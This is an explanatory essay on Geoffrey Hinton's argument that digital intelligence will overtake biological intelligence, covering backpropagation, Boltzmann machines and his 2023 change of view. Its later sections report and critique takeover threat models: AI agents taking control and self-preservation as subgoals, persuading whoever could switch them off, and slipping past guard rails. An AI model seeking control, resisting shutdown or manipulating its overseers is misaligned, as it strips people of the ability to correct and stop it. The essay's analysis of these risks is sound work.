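# Geoffrey Hinton's public arguments that digital intelligence will surpass biological intelligence

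## Who Hinton is and the terms his argument uses

Geoffrey Hinton (born 1947) is a British-Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots. Since spring 2023 he has argued in public that digital intelligence will surpass biological intelligence and may escape human control. According to his University of Toronto biography, he took a degree in experimental psychology at Cambridge in 1970 and a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Edinburgh in 1978, then worked at Sussex, in San Diego and at Carnegie Mellon University before moving to Toronto. In 1986, with Ronald Williams and the psychologist David Rumelhart, he published the paper that popularised backpropagation, the method by which almost all neural networks now learn. Newspapers have called him its inventor, but Hinton told Martin Ford in *Architects of Intelligence*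 (2018) that this was "completely wrong", because Rumelhart had the basic idea and several people had found versions of it before Rumelhart. Hinton sees his own contribution as showing that backpropagation gives a network useful internal representations of words.

AlexNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs, won over the rest of the field in 2012. Two of Hinton's students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built it "with my help", as Hinton told Vassilis Galanos in an oral-history interview in June 2024. It won the ImageNet competition with almost half the error rate of the best existing systems. Google bought the three men's company in 2013 for $44 million, Fortune (2023) reported, and Hinton worked at Google half-time until the end of April 2023. He told Galanos that he left because he was old and took the opportunity to warn about AI. In the months before, he had changed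 his mind about how digital systems compare with brains. He had already shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for what the citation in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019) calls "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" in deep neural networks. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024) attributes Hinton's half mainly to the Boltzmann machine, a network from 1985 that he and Terrence Sejnowski based on statistical physics. His argument about digital minds relies instead on backpropagation, which he told Ford works better, though he finds the Boltzmann machine a much more interesting idea.

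### Neural networks, weights and layers

In conventional software, a programmer writes out the steps, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences compares to a cake recipe. A neural network learns from examples instead, and people program only how it learns. In Nobel Prize Outreach's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton stresses that nobody programmed the resulting system and that its structure came from the data.

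The network consists of many simple units, which Hinton calls neurons, in layers. Each unit holds one number, its activity. To compute that number, a unit takes the activity of every unit that feeds into it, multiplies each by the weight of the connection, adds up the products and puts the sum through a fixed function:

activity = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here the x's are the activities in the layer below, the w's are the weights, and f is a simple function, such as one that maps any sum into the range from 0 to 1. The bottom layer holds the input and the top layer holds the answer. The layers between them are called hidden layers, and a "deep" network has several. Learning changes only the weights, not the wiring or f, so what the network has learned is stored entirely in the weights.

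Hinton illustrated what layers are for in May 2023 at EmTech Digital, a conference of *MIT Technology Review*; the blogger paserbyp (2023) posted a transcript. His example is deciding whether a photograph contains a bird. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels consists of 30,000 numbers, three colour intensities for each pixel, and the task is to turn these numbers into a yes or a no.

A unit in the first hidden layer could detect an edge if it had large positive weights from one column of pixels and large negative weights from the column next to it. The sum is large only when the positive column is bright and its neighbour is dark, because the products cancel if both columns are bright and are small if both are dark. A unit in the next layer could combine two edges that meet at a sharp angle, which may be a beak. Another could combine a ring of edges, which may be an eye or, as Hinton says,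 a knob on a fridge. One layer further up, a unit that responds to a possible beak and a possible eye in the right positions detects a possible head.

A person could wire the edge detector by hand, but doing so for the whole network would be, in Hinton's words, "more or less impossible", especially because the middle layers should also work for things other than birds. These networks have also grown. In 1982 Hopfield worked with 30 units and 435 connections, and found 100 units too many for his computer. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says the largest language models have more than a trillion parameters, nearly all of which are weights.

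### One step of backpropagation

Training starts from random weights, so at first the feature detectors detect nothing in particular. Given a picture of a bird, the network might output 0.5 for "bird" when the correct output is 1. Hinton describes the learning problem as working out how to change each weight so that the output for this picture rises slightly, to 0.501.

A crude way to find out how to adjust a network's weights is to change one weight a little, run the network on a set of examples, keep the change if the results improve and undo it if they get worse, then repeat with the next weight. Hinton described this procedure to Ford as a "dumb mutation algorithm" that works, but incredibly slowly, because each weight needs separate test runs. Backpropagation calculates how changing each weight would affect the results without trying the change, and does so for all the weights at once.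 Hinton said this makes it a billion times faster for a network with a billion weights.

The calculation begins at the output unit. In this example, three detectors feed that unit, and their activities on this picture are 1, 0.5 and 0. The output unit uses the usual S-shaped curve to turn its sum into a probability. At an output of 0.5, the curve has a slope of 0.25, so the sum must rise by about 0.004 for the output to rise by 0.001. Changing a weight affects the sum in proportion to its detector's activity. Raising the three weights by 0.0032, 0.0016 and 0 therefore gives the required increase, since 1 × 0.0032 plus 0.5 × 0.0016 is 0.004. The third weight stays the same because its detector's activity is 0, so changing it would not affect the output.

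Next comes the layer of detectors itself. If a detector has a positive weight to the "bird" output, a little more activity in it would have helped; if the weight is negative, a little less would have. The size of the weight shows how much. So each detector now has its own small error, just as the output unit had, and the same arithmetic yields the changes for the weights below it. The procedure repeats, layer by layer, down to the pixels. This backward passage of the error gives the method its name. (In a real step the weights in every layer move at once, so each moves less than in the sum above.)

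The complete list of these sensitivities, one number per weight, is the gradient. If E stands for the error, the entry for a weight w is ∂E/∂w, the rate at which the error grows as that weight grows, and the update is

new w = old w − η × ∂E/∂w

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Hinton had a hand in this formulation. Rumelhart had worked out how to extend an older rule for networks without hidden layers, Hinton recalled to Patel, in *Geoffrey Hinton on the algorithm powering modern AI*, and Hinton pressed him to present it as descent along a gradient.

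The adjustment moves the output only to 0.501, though the right answer is 1, because the gradient is reliable only close to the current weights. It gives the effect of changing each weight as if the others stayed fixed, which is no longer accurate when many weights change by a lot at once. A large change to suit one picture of a bird could also worsen the answer for the next picture, which may show a fridge. In practice, programmers average the gradient over a batch of examples, take a small step, and repeat this many times.

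The process is not guaranteed to end at the best possible weights. This bothered people for decades, because they expected networks to get stuck at settings that no small change could improve, even though much better ones existed elsewhere. LeCun says in *Neural Net Worth*, in Communications of the ACM, that settings bad enough to matter turned out to be fairly rare, and that experiments rather than theorems convinced the field.

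Backpropagation differs from the learning rule in the Academy's Nobel illustration, in which connections strengthen between units that are active at the same time. That rule is the neuroscientist Donald Hebb's hypothesis. Backpropagation will weaken a connection between two active units whenever that reduces the error.

### Language models

A language model is a network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Its top layer has one output for each token in its vocabulary, which gives the probability that the token comes next. In training, the right answer is the token that actually came next in the text, so nobody has to label anything. That token takes the place of "bird", and backpropagation adjusts the weights to make it slightly more probable. To generate text, a program runs the model forward, picks a token according to the probabilities, adds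 it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A large language model is a very big network of this kind, and developers train it further to turn it into a chatbot.

Hinton often points out that he built a tiny language model in 1985. It learned facts about family trees, so that given "Charlotte" and "mother", it had to produce "Victoria". He said at EmTech that it had 112 training examples and represented each word by six numbers, which it learned through backpropagation. In the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he said the model stored no sentences, yet could complete ones that were not in its training data. Hinton regards today's chatbots as its descendants. They are trained in a similar way, but a result on 112 examples can't settle what a model with a trillion weights has learned.

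### Digital and analog hardware

Backpropagation requires exact knowledge of every weight in the network it is adjusting and of how every unit responded. Whether that knowledge is available depends on the machine.

No two chips are physically identical. A digital chip treats any voltage in one range as a 1 and any voltage in another as a 0, so small differences between components don't matter. Hinton (2023) notes in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that this requires high energy use and precise manufacture. The benefit is that software is separate from hardware. The weights are a file of numbers, and anyone can load that file onto a thousand machines and run the same network on all of them, or load it onto a new machine if one burns out. Different kinds of chip may round the last digits differently, but the stored weights are identical.

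In an analog machine, physical quantities represent numbers directly. An activity might be a voltage, and a weight might be the conductance of a component, which is how easily current flows through it. The current is then the product of the two, and currents that meet in a wire add together, so the circuit does all of a unit's multiplying and adding using very little power. But conductances vary from one component to the next, and nobody knows exactly how a given device will respond. A learning method could still find settings that suit a particular device, but they would be of little use in any other. The knowledge would be lost with the hardware, which is why Hinton calls such computing "mortal". He also says that no learning procedure yet found for analog hardware scales up nearly as well as backpropagation does on digital machines.

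In this scheme, brains count as analog devices. Hinton told the EmTech audience that he can't copy his weights into someone else's brain because the two brains are different.

### Synapses

"Weights" is a figure of speech when applied to a brain. Brains have synapses, the junctions through which one neuron signals to another, mostly by releasing chemicals. Learning strengthens some synapses and weakens others, and the inventors of artificial networks borrowed this feature.

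The similarity between weights and synapses is limited. A weight is a single number that a programmer can read, copy and set to any value, and it can switch between positive and negative during training. A synapse is living tissue whose effect varies with its recent activity and chemical surroundings, and one that excites the receiving neuron does not normally switch to inhibiting it. Neurons also differ from artificial units. They are cells with elaborate internal machinery, and they send brief pulses with some randomness in the timing, while an artificial unit passes on a steady number. These differences matter for any claim that compares the two. Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton, on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, compared about 100 trillion connections in a human brain with one trillion in the biggest chatbots. That comparison counts one synapse as equal to one weight, but no one has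 established how many weights equal one synapse.

### Where Hinton has made the argument

The public record since spring 2023 consists mostly of three kinds of appearance:

- television interviews, among them the one on *60 Minutes*;
- public lectures, such as the one at Cambridge in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) and the Oxford one in University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024);
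- podcasts and radio conversations, for example with *The New Yorker*'s Joshua Rothman in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*.

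## Hinton's search for how the brain learns, 1972 to 2023

By the time Hinton began giving these talks and interviews, he had spent half a century trying to find out how the brain learns. He built neural networks mainly to test ideas about that, and good engineering was a welcome side effect. In *Geoffrey Hinton on the Exploration of Thought*, an April 2022 episode of the podcast Theory and Practice, he agreed that teaching computers to classify things had never been his main interest. A year later he was telling television audiences that artificial neural networks might already learn better than the brain.

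### Holograms and Edinburgh

In 1966 a schoolfriend, Inman Harvey, told Hinton about holograms, which were then new. A hologram records each part of a scene across the whole plate, rather than at one place as an ordinary photograph does, so a broken-off piece still shows the entire scene, only less sharply. Hinton recalls in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* that Harvey was interested in the idea that the brain stores a memory in a similar way, across neurons in many places. The psychologist Karl Lashley had already found some evidence for this. When he removed parts of rats' brains after the rats had learned a maze, how much he removed mattered more than which part.

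Hinton stayed interested after Harvey lost interest. He took physiology at Cambridge to learn how the central nervous system works, but the lecturers explained only how a pulse travels along a nerve fibre. Philosophy and psychology didn't help him either. In *Machine Learning*, a podcast interview from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, he says he then became a carpenter, until he met one so much better that academia seemed easier.

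Hinton arrived in Edinburgh in 1972 to work with Christopher Longuet-Higgins, an eminent chemist who had switched to neural networks and studied holographic memory. But Longuet-Higgins was giving up on networks, largely because of a thesis by Terry Winograd, whose program obeyed typed instructions about moving coloured blocks in a simulated world. The program belonged to symbolic AI, in which programmers write knowledge as symbols and rules. Hinton's fellow students objected to networks because Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved in 1969 that a network with one layer of learnable weights can't do some simple things, such as computing whether two inputs are the same. The proof did not cover deeper networks, but nobody knew how to train those, and most people concluded that neural networks had no future.

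Many of Hinton's meetings with his supervisor turned into shouting matches. He kept promising to switch to symbolic AI if he couldn't make networks work in six months, and after six months he would ask for another six. He told Galanos in the University of Edinburgh interview that he was lucky he hadn't said it would take 50 years.

Hinton kept going because he reasoned that there must be some procedure by which a big network of neurons learns. The brain has to work somehow, and people learn things, such as reading, that evolution can't have built in. This is a good argument that the procedure exists, but it doesn't show that anyone will find it or that it would be the best procedure for a computer.

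In his first talk to the Edinburgh group, in 1973, Hinton presented a brain-like design for a neural network that could do recursion, which colleagues had told him networks couldn't do. In recursion, a procedure calls itself partway through, as when a reader has to process one sentence inside another. Hinton's network used the same neurons and weights for the inner task as for the outer one, and kept its place in the outer task through "fast weights", changes to the connections that soon fade. The audience asked why he didn't just use a programming language. Almost 50 years later, on Theory and Practice, he still listed fast weights among the things AI was missing, because the brain's synapses, he said, certainly adapt at many different speeds.

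### Boltzmann machines as a theory of the brain

Hinton was better received in San Diego, where Rumelhart and the psychologist Don Norman thought neural networks were worth considering. He also got to know Terrence Sejnowski there, and they came up with the learning procedure that Hinton most wanted to be true.

A Boltzmann machine consists of units that are either on (1) or off (0). Connections run both ways, with the same weight in each direction. A unit adds up the weights from all its neighbours that are currently on, and the sum sets the probability that it switches on itself. Because of this randomness the network never settles. It wanders from one pattern of activity to another, and visits some patterns far more often than others. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for gases gives the frequencies. Each pattern has an energy,

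E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the states of two connected units and the sum runs over all connected pairs. The probability of a pattern is proportional to e⁻ᴱ, so patterns in which strongly connected units are on together have low energy and turn up often.

Some of the units are visible, which means that they can hold data such as the pixels of a face. The rest are hidden. The aim of learning is that the network, left to run on its own, should produce faces about as often as the data do, and rarely produce anything else. Training alternates between two phases, which Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*, calls waking and sleeping. In the waking phase, the programmer fixes the visible units to a real face, lets the hidden units run, and records how often each pair of connected units is on together. In the sleeping phase the programmer releases the visible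 units, so that the network generates patterns of its own, and takes the same measurement. Then each weight changes in proportion to the difference:

change in wᵢⱼ = η × (⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩ with data − ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩ without data)

The angle brackets stand for an average over many samples, and η is again a small step size. If two units are on together 30 per cent of the time when the network is shown real faces, and 50 per cent of the time when it runs freely, the difference is −0.2. The weight between them therefore falls, and they are on together less often when the network runs freely. Learning stops when the two averages agree for every pair.

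The waking half is Hebb's rule, which on its own could only push these weights up. The sleeping half subtracts whatever the network would have produced anyway. Surprisingly, this difference is exactly the gradient of the log-probability that the network assigns to the data. Each connection therefore gets the same kind of information that backpropagation calculates, but it needs only how often the two units it joins are on together, and no error has to travel backwards.

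The Boltzmann machine would appeal to someone looking for the brain's method, and Hinton told Rothman, "If I was God, I'd make it true." A synapse has access to little beyond the two neurons it joins, and a Boltzmann machine needs only that information to learn. It learns useful hidden units without a teacher supplying the right answers, and it suggests a purpose for sleep.

Large Boltzmann machines, however, learned badly. After every small change to the weights, the network has to run for a long time before its averages are reliable, and the difference between two noisy averages is noisier still. Rothman reports that their own randomness tended to overwhelm bigger machines. LeCun thought the algorithm ugly for that reason and preferred backpropagation. Boltzmann machines also require each connection to have the same strength in both directions, which fits biology poorly because a synapse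 normally carries signals one way.

Hinton slowly changed his mind about Boltzmann machines. In 2024 he described them to Galanos as "a great idea that never worked that well", and he told the software entrepreneur Joel Hellermark that he no longer thought the brain works the way they do. In his Nobel lecture that December, he said he was still optimistic about one part of the idea, that the brain would turn out to use sleep for unlearning.

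### Backpropagation, and attempts to replace it

While Hinton was working on Boltzmann machines with Sejnowski, he was also working on backpropagation with Rumelhart and Williams, but he thought much less of it. He had co-written *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the two-volume work that made neural networks popular again, and he withdrew shortly before publication because its main subject was backpropagation. Backpropagation seemed to him then "a silly idea" compared with the Boltzmann machine. He told Mitchell on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab podcast that withdrawing was a mistake.

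The 1986 paper in *Nature* was three pages long, and one of its referees said the small family-tree network won him over. The three researchers warned that their procedure was not "a plausible model of learning in brains". One reason, according to Rothman, is that a brain can't go back and check its past performance. But the researchers also concluded that, because following a gradient had produced good internal representations, it was worth looking for a way real neurons might follow one. Much of Hinton's work over the next 36 years went into that search.

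The wake-sleep algorithm, which Hinton published in 1995 with Peter Dayan, Brendan Frey and Radford Neal, uses two sets of weights: recognition weights, which run upwards from the data to its hidden causes, and generative weights, which run downwards from causes to data. In the wake phase, the recognition weights interpret a real image, and the generative weights change so that each layer can better reproduce the activity in the layer below. In the sleep phase, the generative weights produce a fantasy from the top down. Because the network generated the fantasy, its true causes are available, and the recognition weights change to recover them better. Each weight again needs only local information, and learning no longer requires a long wait for reliable averages. However, the recognition weights are trained on fantasies, which look nothing like real images early in training, so the changes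 to these weights don't follow the true gradient.

This line of work had a success around 2005, when Hinton and his students stacked "restricted" Boltzmann machines, which run much faster because they have no connections within a layer, and refined the stack with a version of wake-sleep. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the stack did slightly better than support vector machines, the method then in favour, without using backpropagation. Hinton spoke about this with pleasure on Theory and Practice. But digits are an easy test, and AlexNet later used backpropagation to learn from more than a million labelled photographs.

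Hinton continued his search in 2017 with a paper on capsules, written with Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst. A normal image network detects whether a feature is present but tends to discard its exact position. A capsule is a small group of units whose joint activity also represents the feature's position, size and orientation. A nose capsule and a mouth capsule can then each predict where the whole face should be. If the predictions agree, the network has good evidence for a face, and if the nose is in the wrong place, they won't agree. Hinton thought this was closer to how people see. Capsules did well on digits, including overlapping ones, but never replaced ordinary networks on large collections of photographs. They resembled the brain only in their structure, since Hinton's team trained them by backpropagation.

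In September of that year he told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation and that his view was to throw it all away and start again. He told Ford a year later that he had been talking about understanding the brain and that the report had left out this context, but people still quote the remark as the inventor disowning his invention. He said that if the brain doesn't use backpropagation, whatever it does use would be an interesting candidate for machines, but he had no wish to get rid of the method on which all successful deep learning relied. Even this explanation shows that he expected engineers to learn something from the brain's method once somebody found it.

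That expectation lasted until the end of 2022. In April of that year, on Theory and Practice, he predicted two kinds of computer. "Immortal" computers, today's digital machines, were great for banking and other work where mistakes matter. "Mortal" computers would be cheap analog devices, grown rather than precisely manufactured, and each would be slightly different, like the root balls of plants in identical pots. His example was a toaster you could talk to about your toast, with a two-dollar chip that runs on a few watts and has abilities like those of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. A mortal computer could pass on what it had learned only by distillation, which means training a younger one to imitate it. He presented this as the direction hardware should take. He also complained that digital chips held networks back, because they fetch weights from memory slowly and so have to use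 the same weights on a whole batch of examples, which rules out fast weights.

In December 2022 he proposed the forward-forward algorithm, a learning procedure suited to such machines. It replaces backpropagation's backward pass with a second forward pass. Each layer learns to respond strongly to real data in one pass and weakly to false data in the other. The two passes clearly resemble waking and sleeping. Hinton reported that the algorithm was somewhat slower than backpropagation and didn't generalise quite as well on several toy problems, and he recommended it mainly as a model of the cortex and for low-power analog hardware.

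### Early 2023

Five months later, on 9 May 2023, Hinton told the interviewer Hari Sreenivasan on American public television that he had changed his mind "after about 50 years". He had always thought people would improve digital intelligence by making it more like the brain, but now he suspected they already had something quite different and better. In Amanpour and Company's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), he names three ingredients.

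Hinton had been using jokes to test whether large language models really understood anything. "A year or two ago" he had tried this with Google's PaLM and was slightly shocked that it could explain why his jokes were funny. ChatGPT later gave him a similar surprise. When Fox News asked for an interview, Rothman writes, Hinton replied that "Fox News is an oxy moron", then asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. It first answered that Fox News is fake news. It came up with the addictive drug OxyContin only after Hinton pointed to the space before "moron". Even with that hint, the answer is impressive for a pun nobody had labelled.

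Hinton also reckoned that chatbots had thousands of times more common-sense knowledge than any one person, even though they had only about a hundredth as many connections as the brain. This strongly suggested to him that they had a better way of getting information into the connections.

He dated the third to "a couple months ago", which means about March 2023. He had suddenly become convinced that the brain's learning algorithm wasn't as good as the one in digital systems, in particular because brains can't exchange information fast. Ten thousand copies of a model can each learn from different data and then share what they learned by copying weights, while people have to use sentences. This answer combines a claim about how well a single network learns from its data with a separate claim about how fast networks can combine what they have learned. The first depends on the learning algorithm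 and the second on whether the networks are exact copies, so brains could have the better algorithm and still exchange information more slowly.

In later accounts, Hinton gave the same date for his change of view but emphasized different reasons. Speaking to Mitchell on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab podcast, he explained it entirely by copies that share gradients. On the science programme StarTalk in February 2026, according to a transcript by The Singju Post, he began with the learning algorithm. He said that nobody knows how a brain gets the information it needs to strengthen or weaken a connection, but that people know how to do this in digital computers, and that this was what made him nervous at the beginning of 2023.

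### New evidence or old facts

Hinton already knew nearly all of this. Digital networks' weights could always be copied, and he had described that advantage in April 2022, when he called such machines immortal. Pooling dated back to at least 2012, when a Google team under Jeff Dean published a system that trained many copies of one network on different portions of the data and combined their gradients. Hinton spent that summer at Google working with Dean. He had also known for decades roughly how many connections the brain has.

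The new element was how well the systems worked. Hinton had chosen explaining a joke as his test before any machine passed it, so PaLM's success was proper evidence and he was right to change his view. But it was evidence about whether language models understand, and by his own dating he had it within a few months of the toaster prediction. He still proposed another brain-like algorithm in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT appeared and made the breadth of these models' knowledge obvious to anyone with a browser.

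Hinton's reversal seems to be mostly a reinterpretation, prompted by new evidence, of facts he already had. While digital networks were worse than people at nearly everything that mattered, the ability to copy their weights was a minor convenience that he was willing to give up for cheaper hardware. Once the networks could hold a conversation about almost anything, that ability began to look like a decisive advantage.

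Hinton's reasons are all public and anyone can check them, so other people should defer to him less than if he had left Google after seeing some alarming result in its laboratories. When Sreenivasan asked him what he could say now that he couldn't have said a few months earlier, he answered, "Not much, really." But Hinton wasn't promoting a favourite idea, because he gave up the belief that had guided most of his 50 years of work.

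Hinton's argument has a weakness, because he ranks the brain's learning algorithm below backpropagation while saying that nobody knows what the brain's algorithm is. He infers its quality by comparing how much people and chatbots know. His own record is consistent with that inference, since every brain-like procedure he tried did worse than backpropagation on large problems. But it is equally consistent with his never having found the right procedure, and the argument he relied on as a student, that the brain has to work somehow, favours this second explanation.

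Hinton is still looking for how the brain learns. In October 2026 he told Nayeema Raza, on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*, that he had gone back to the wake-sleep algorithm with OpenAI's GPT as an assistant. According to *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026), an account of the episode on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, he had a half-formed idea about how the recognition and generative halves of the network share knowledge. GPT identified a problem with the idea and suggested an experiment. A trial on a small dataset looked promising, so he asked for a larger one and had the results within minutes. He said each such round used to take about a week with a graduate student. Huxiu gives no figures for the results, so the account is better evidence of how fast the work went than of whether the idea is right. Hinton chose the problem himself and had been working on it since the 1990s.

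## The argument as Hinton gives it in full

Within days of leaving Google, Hinton went through his reasons from beginning to end. Will Douglas Heaven of *MIT Technology Review* interviewed him at EmTech Digital on 3 May 2023, and Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future* is a machine transcript of the whole conversation. The lectures go further into the computer science. Hinton gave "Two Paths to Intelligence" at Cambridge that month and again in Toronto in July, at the computational linguistics conference for which he wrote the abstract *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023). From October 2023 he used the title "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?" for lectures in Toronto, Oxford, Bristol and Shanghai. (The Hinton Lectures in Toronto are a separate event that bears his name. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment,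 spoke there in November 2026.)

The abstracts don't all go equally far. The Cambridge one, which CSER published, ends with digital computation that may soon be much more intelligent than people, and takeover doesn't come up. Hinton's abstract for the later title repeats much of that text and adds a warning about control. The University of Bristol abstract from June 2025 lists only two advantages of being digital, immortality and sharing, and no longer mentions backpropagation. The strongest version combines all of this with the EmTech conversation, and has seven steps:

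1. Exactly the same digital model can run on many machines.
2. The copies can pool what they learn from different data by averaging the changes to their weights. Hinton compares a doctor who has seen 1,000 patients with one who has seen 100 million, and who will have noticed trends that don't show up in a thousand cases.
3. The knowledge outlives the hardware. "So we've got immortality, but it's not for us," Hinton says in the account by Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.
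4. Backpropagation may pack more knowledge into fewer connections than the brain's learning algorithm does.
5. Digital systems will therefore come to know more than people and, in time, to reason better.
6. A system that can create its own subgoals will seek control, because control helps it achieve its other goals.
7. A system much smarter than people will be able to persuade whoever could stop it. It will have read "everything Machiavelli ever wrote". People will be like a two-year-old whose parent offers peas or cauliflower, and who doesn't realise that it's possible to have neither.

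Copying, pooling and immortality depend on the separation of software from hardware. Pooling also requires that averaging the changes combines what the copies have learned. The claim about backpropagation depends on neither condition, and at EmTech Hinton introduced pooling as "a separate piece of the argument".

### From knowing more to reasoning better

Hinton moves from "far better at acquiring knowledge" to "much more intelligent than us" within one sentence of his abstract. The second claim does not follow from the first, since a system could know far more than anyone and still reason poorly. In May 2023 he said himself that reasoning was the area where people were still better.

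Hinton thought the gap was closing. He had told GPT-4 that his house had white, blue and yellow rooms, that yellow paint fades to white within a year, and that he wanted every room to be white in two years. It told him to paint the blue rooms yellow. He thought the solution was odd but would work, and he estimated the model's reasoning at "an IQ of like 80 or 90".

An audience member objected that a system which learns only what people teach it couldn't do thought experiments as Einstein did. Hinton answered with the example of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess. One part of it evaluates positions, another suggests sensible moves, and a third looks ahead by playing out long sequences of moves. A program that learned from human experts' games and had no look-ahead would still play pretty well. He thought chatbots were at that stage, with the intuition but not the calculation. He expected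 them to get much smarter once they could reason internally and check whether their own beliefs were consistent. In a lecture in Hobart in January 2026, according to a summary on the site Stellar Moments (2026), he added that a system could use contradictions among its own beliefs as a learning signal, so that it would no longer depend on people to correct it.

The analogy works better for some subjects than for others. In chess, the rules determine who has won, so looking ahead produces a reliable verdict. Consistency is a weaker test because beliefs can be consistent and false. Hinton recognised part of this problem, saying that chatbots learn from people who contradict one another and might have to learn what follows within one ideology at a time. Mathematics is much closer to chess because a computer can check a proof, and it is also his best recent example. According to a Chinese translation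 published by Ifeng (2026), he said on the PBS programme *Firing Line* in November 2026 that AI systems were already better at mathematics than almost all mathematicians.

### From goals to control

None of this gives a machine a reason to take over. Heaven raised this at EmTech, and Hinton called it "a very good point". He said evolution gave people goals that they find very hard to turn off, such as avoiding injury, eating and reproducing. As an example of what happens when people don't reproduce, he gave the Shakers, a religious group who didn't believe in sex and have more or less died out. Digital systems didn't evolve, he said, so they have no such built-in goals, and if people can give them the right ones, "maybe it'll all be okay".

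Hinton expects the trouble to come from subgoals. A useful agent has to be able to set them, and one that helps with almost any goal is to "get more control", as he put it to Rothman. Later versions of the argument add survival. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025) quotes him as saying in Shanghai in July 2025 that agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people assign to them. The reasoning is the same as for control. A system that someone has switched off can't finish its task, so it has a reason to stay on even if it doesn't fear death.

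This step depends on the system's goals, because a system that answers one question and stops gains little from running a power station, while one with a large, open-ended task might gain a lot. Hinton's example in September 2026 was an AI with the job of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that a moderately intelligent agent would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide in order to have a better world to live in. More intelligence therefore makes this misunderstanding less likely, but it doesn't remove the incentive to take control. Hinton said that a system much smarter than people would often take control simply "because that's the way to get stuff done".

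Hinton reaches the same conclusion through a second argument, based on competition, which *Noema Magazine* editor Gardels describes in his account of the Oxford lecture. If several superintelligences compete, the one that grabs the most resources becomes the smartest, and competition favours the aggressive ones. Systems that happen to seek control win, even if none of them has worked out that control is useful. This argument is in tension with Hinton's claim in his own abstract that digital minds should be less susceptible to religion and wars because they did not evolve. If competition among them amounts to evolution, that reason no longer applies once they start competing.

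### Three conclusions

Hinton concludes from these steps that machines will know more than people, that they will be more intelligent overall, and that they will take over. These conclusions depend on different things, but he sometimes treats them as one. Gardels does the same when he summarises the Oxford lecture as the claim that digital computation is better at acquiring knowledge "and thus will one day prevail".

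| Step | Machines know more | Machines are more intelligent overall | Machines take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | Needed for pooling | Helpful | Not needed |
| Pooling | Hinton's main reason, but a fast enough single machine would do | Helpful | Not needed |
| Knowledge outlives hardware | Helpful | Helpful | Makes shutdown harder |
| Backpropagation beats the brain | Not needed at large enough scale | Not needed at large enough scale | Not needed |
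| Better reasoning | Not needed | Needed | Needed for planning and persuasion |
| Control as a subgoal | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, unless a person orders the takeover |
| Persuasion | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, unless there is another way past people |

Hinton's argument depends least on the claim about backpropagation. He could be wrong about the brain and still be right about which kind of system ends up knowing more. Suppose the brain's algorithm learns ten times as much from every example. A network that sees a thousand times as many examples would still learn a hundred times as much as the brain, if what it learns from each one simply adds up. In practice examples repeat one another, so the advantage would be smaller. If the network also needs ten times as many connections to store the same amount of knowledge, its developers can build a bigger network and pay for the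 electricity.

The takeover worry is even less tied to the details, because the steps about subgoals and persuasion don't depend on how a system learned or whether it has copies. Any machine that plans and persuades much better than people would raise the same problem, even an analog one whose knowledge is lost when its hardware fails. Refuting the comparison of connections therefore doesn't answer the warning. An audience may also accept everything Hinton says about copying, pooling and immortality without yet having any reason to expect a takeover. His lectures can obscure this because he spends much of them on what makes digital systems learn well, while the frightening conclusion rests on the steps about subgoals and persuasion.

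When Heaven asked why engineers couldn't build in guard rails, Hinton answered that these systems can write programs and that people will certainly let them run those programs. He asked Heaven to imagine a two-year-old making rules for what his father may do. The father, he said, could probably follow the rules and still get what he wanted.

How strongly Hinton states the takeover conclusion also varies. His abstract makes a conditional claim, that "if a digital super-intelligence ever wanted to take control", people probably could not stop it. At Toronto in October 2023 he made a forecast, "My guess is that they will take over", and added that he hoped he was wrong, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. The forecast is a much bigger claim because it requires superintelligence to arrive, some system to want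 control, and people to fail to stop it. If each of these had an 80 per cent chance given the ones before (figures chosen only to show the arithmetic), the conditional would be 80 per cent likely to hold but the takeover only about 51 per cent likely. The second condition is more likely to be met if many superintelligent systems exist, since only one has to want control.

A takeover would not necessarily cause human extinction either. At EmTech, Hinton imagined machines that keep people around for a while to run the power stations, "but after that maybe not". Whether the machines would get rid of people depends on what they care about, which none of the seven steps establishes.

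### What Hinton concedes

At EmTech, Hinton said he wished AI were like climate change, where the remedy is painful but clear. For AI, he said, it was "not clear there is a solution". In the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation* he said that nobody really knows what will happen. People might manage to keep smarter machines benevolent, and more concerned about humans than about themselves, "but maybe not". These doubts mostly concern takeover. He was less doubtful that machines would surpass people. When someone asked whether training data would run out, he allowed one "ray of hope", that models might have used up all human knowledge and would get no smarter. He didn't expect this, because video still held plenty of information about how the world works.

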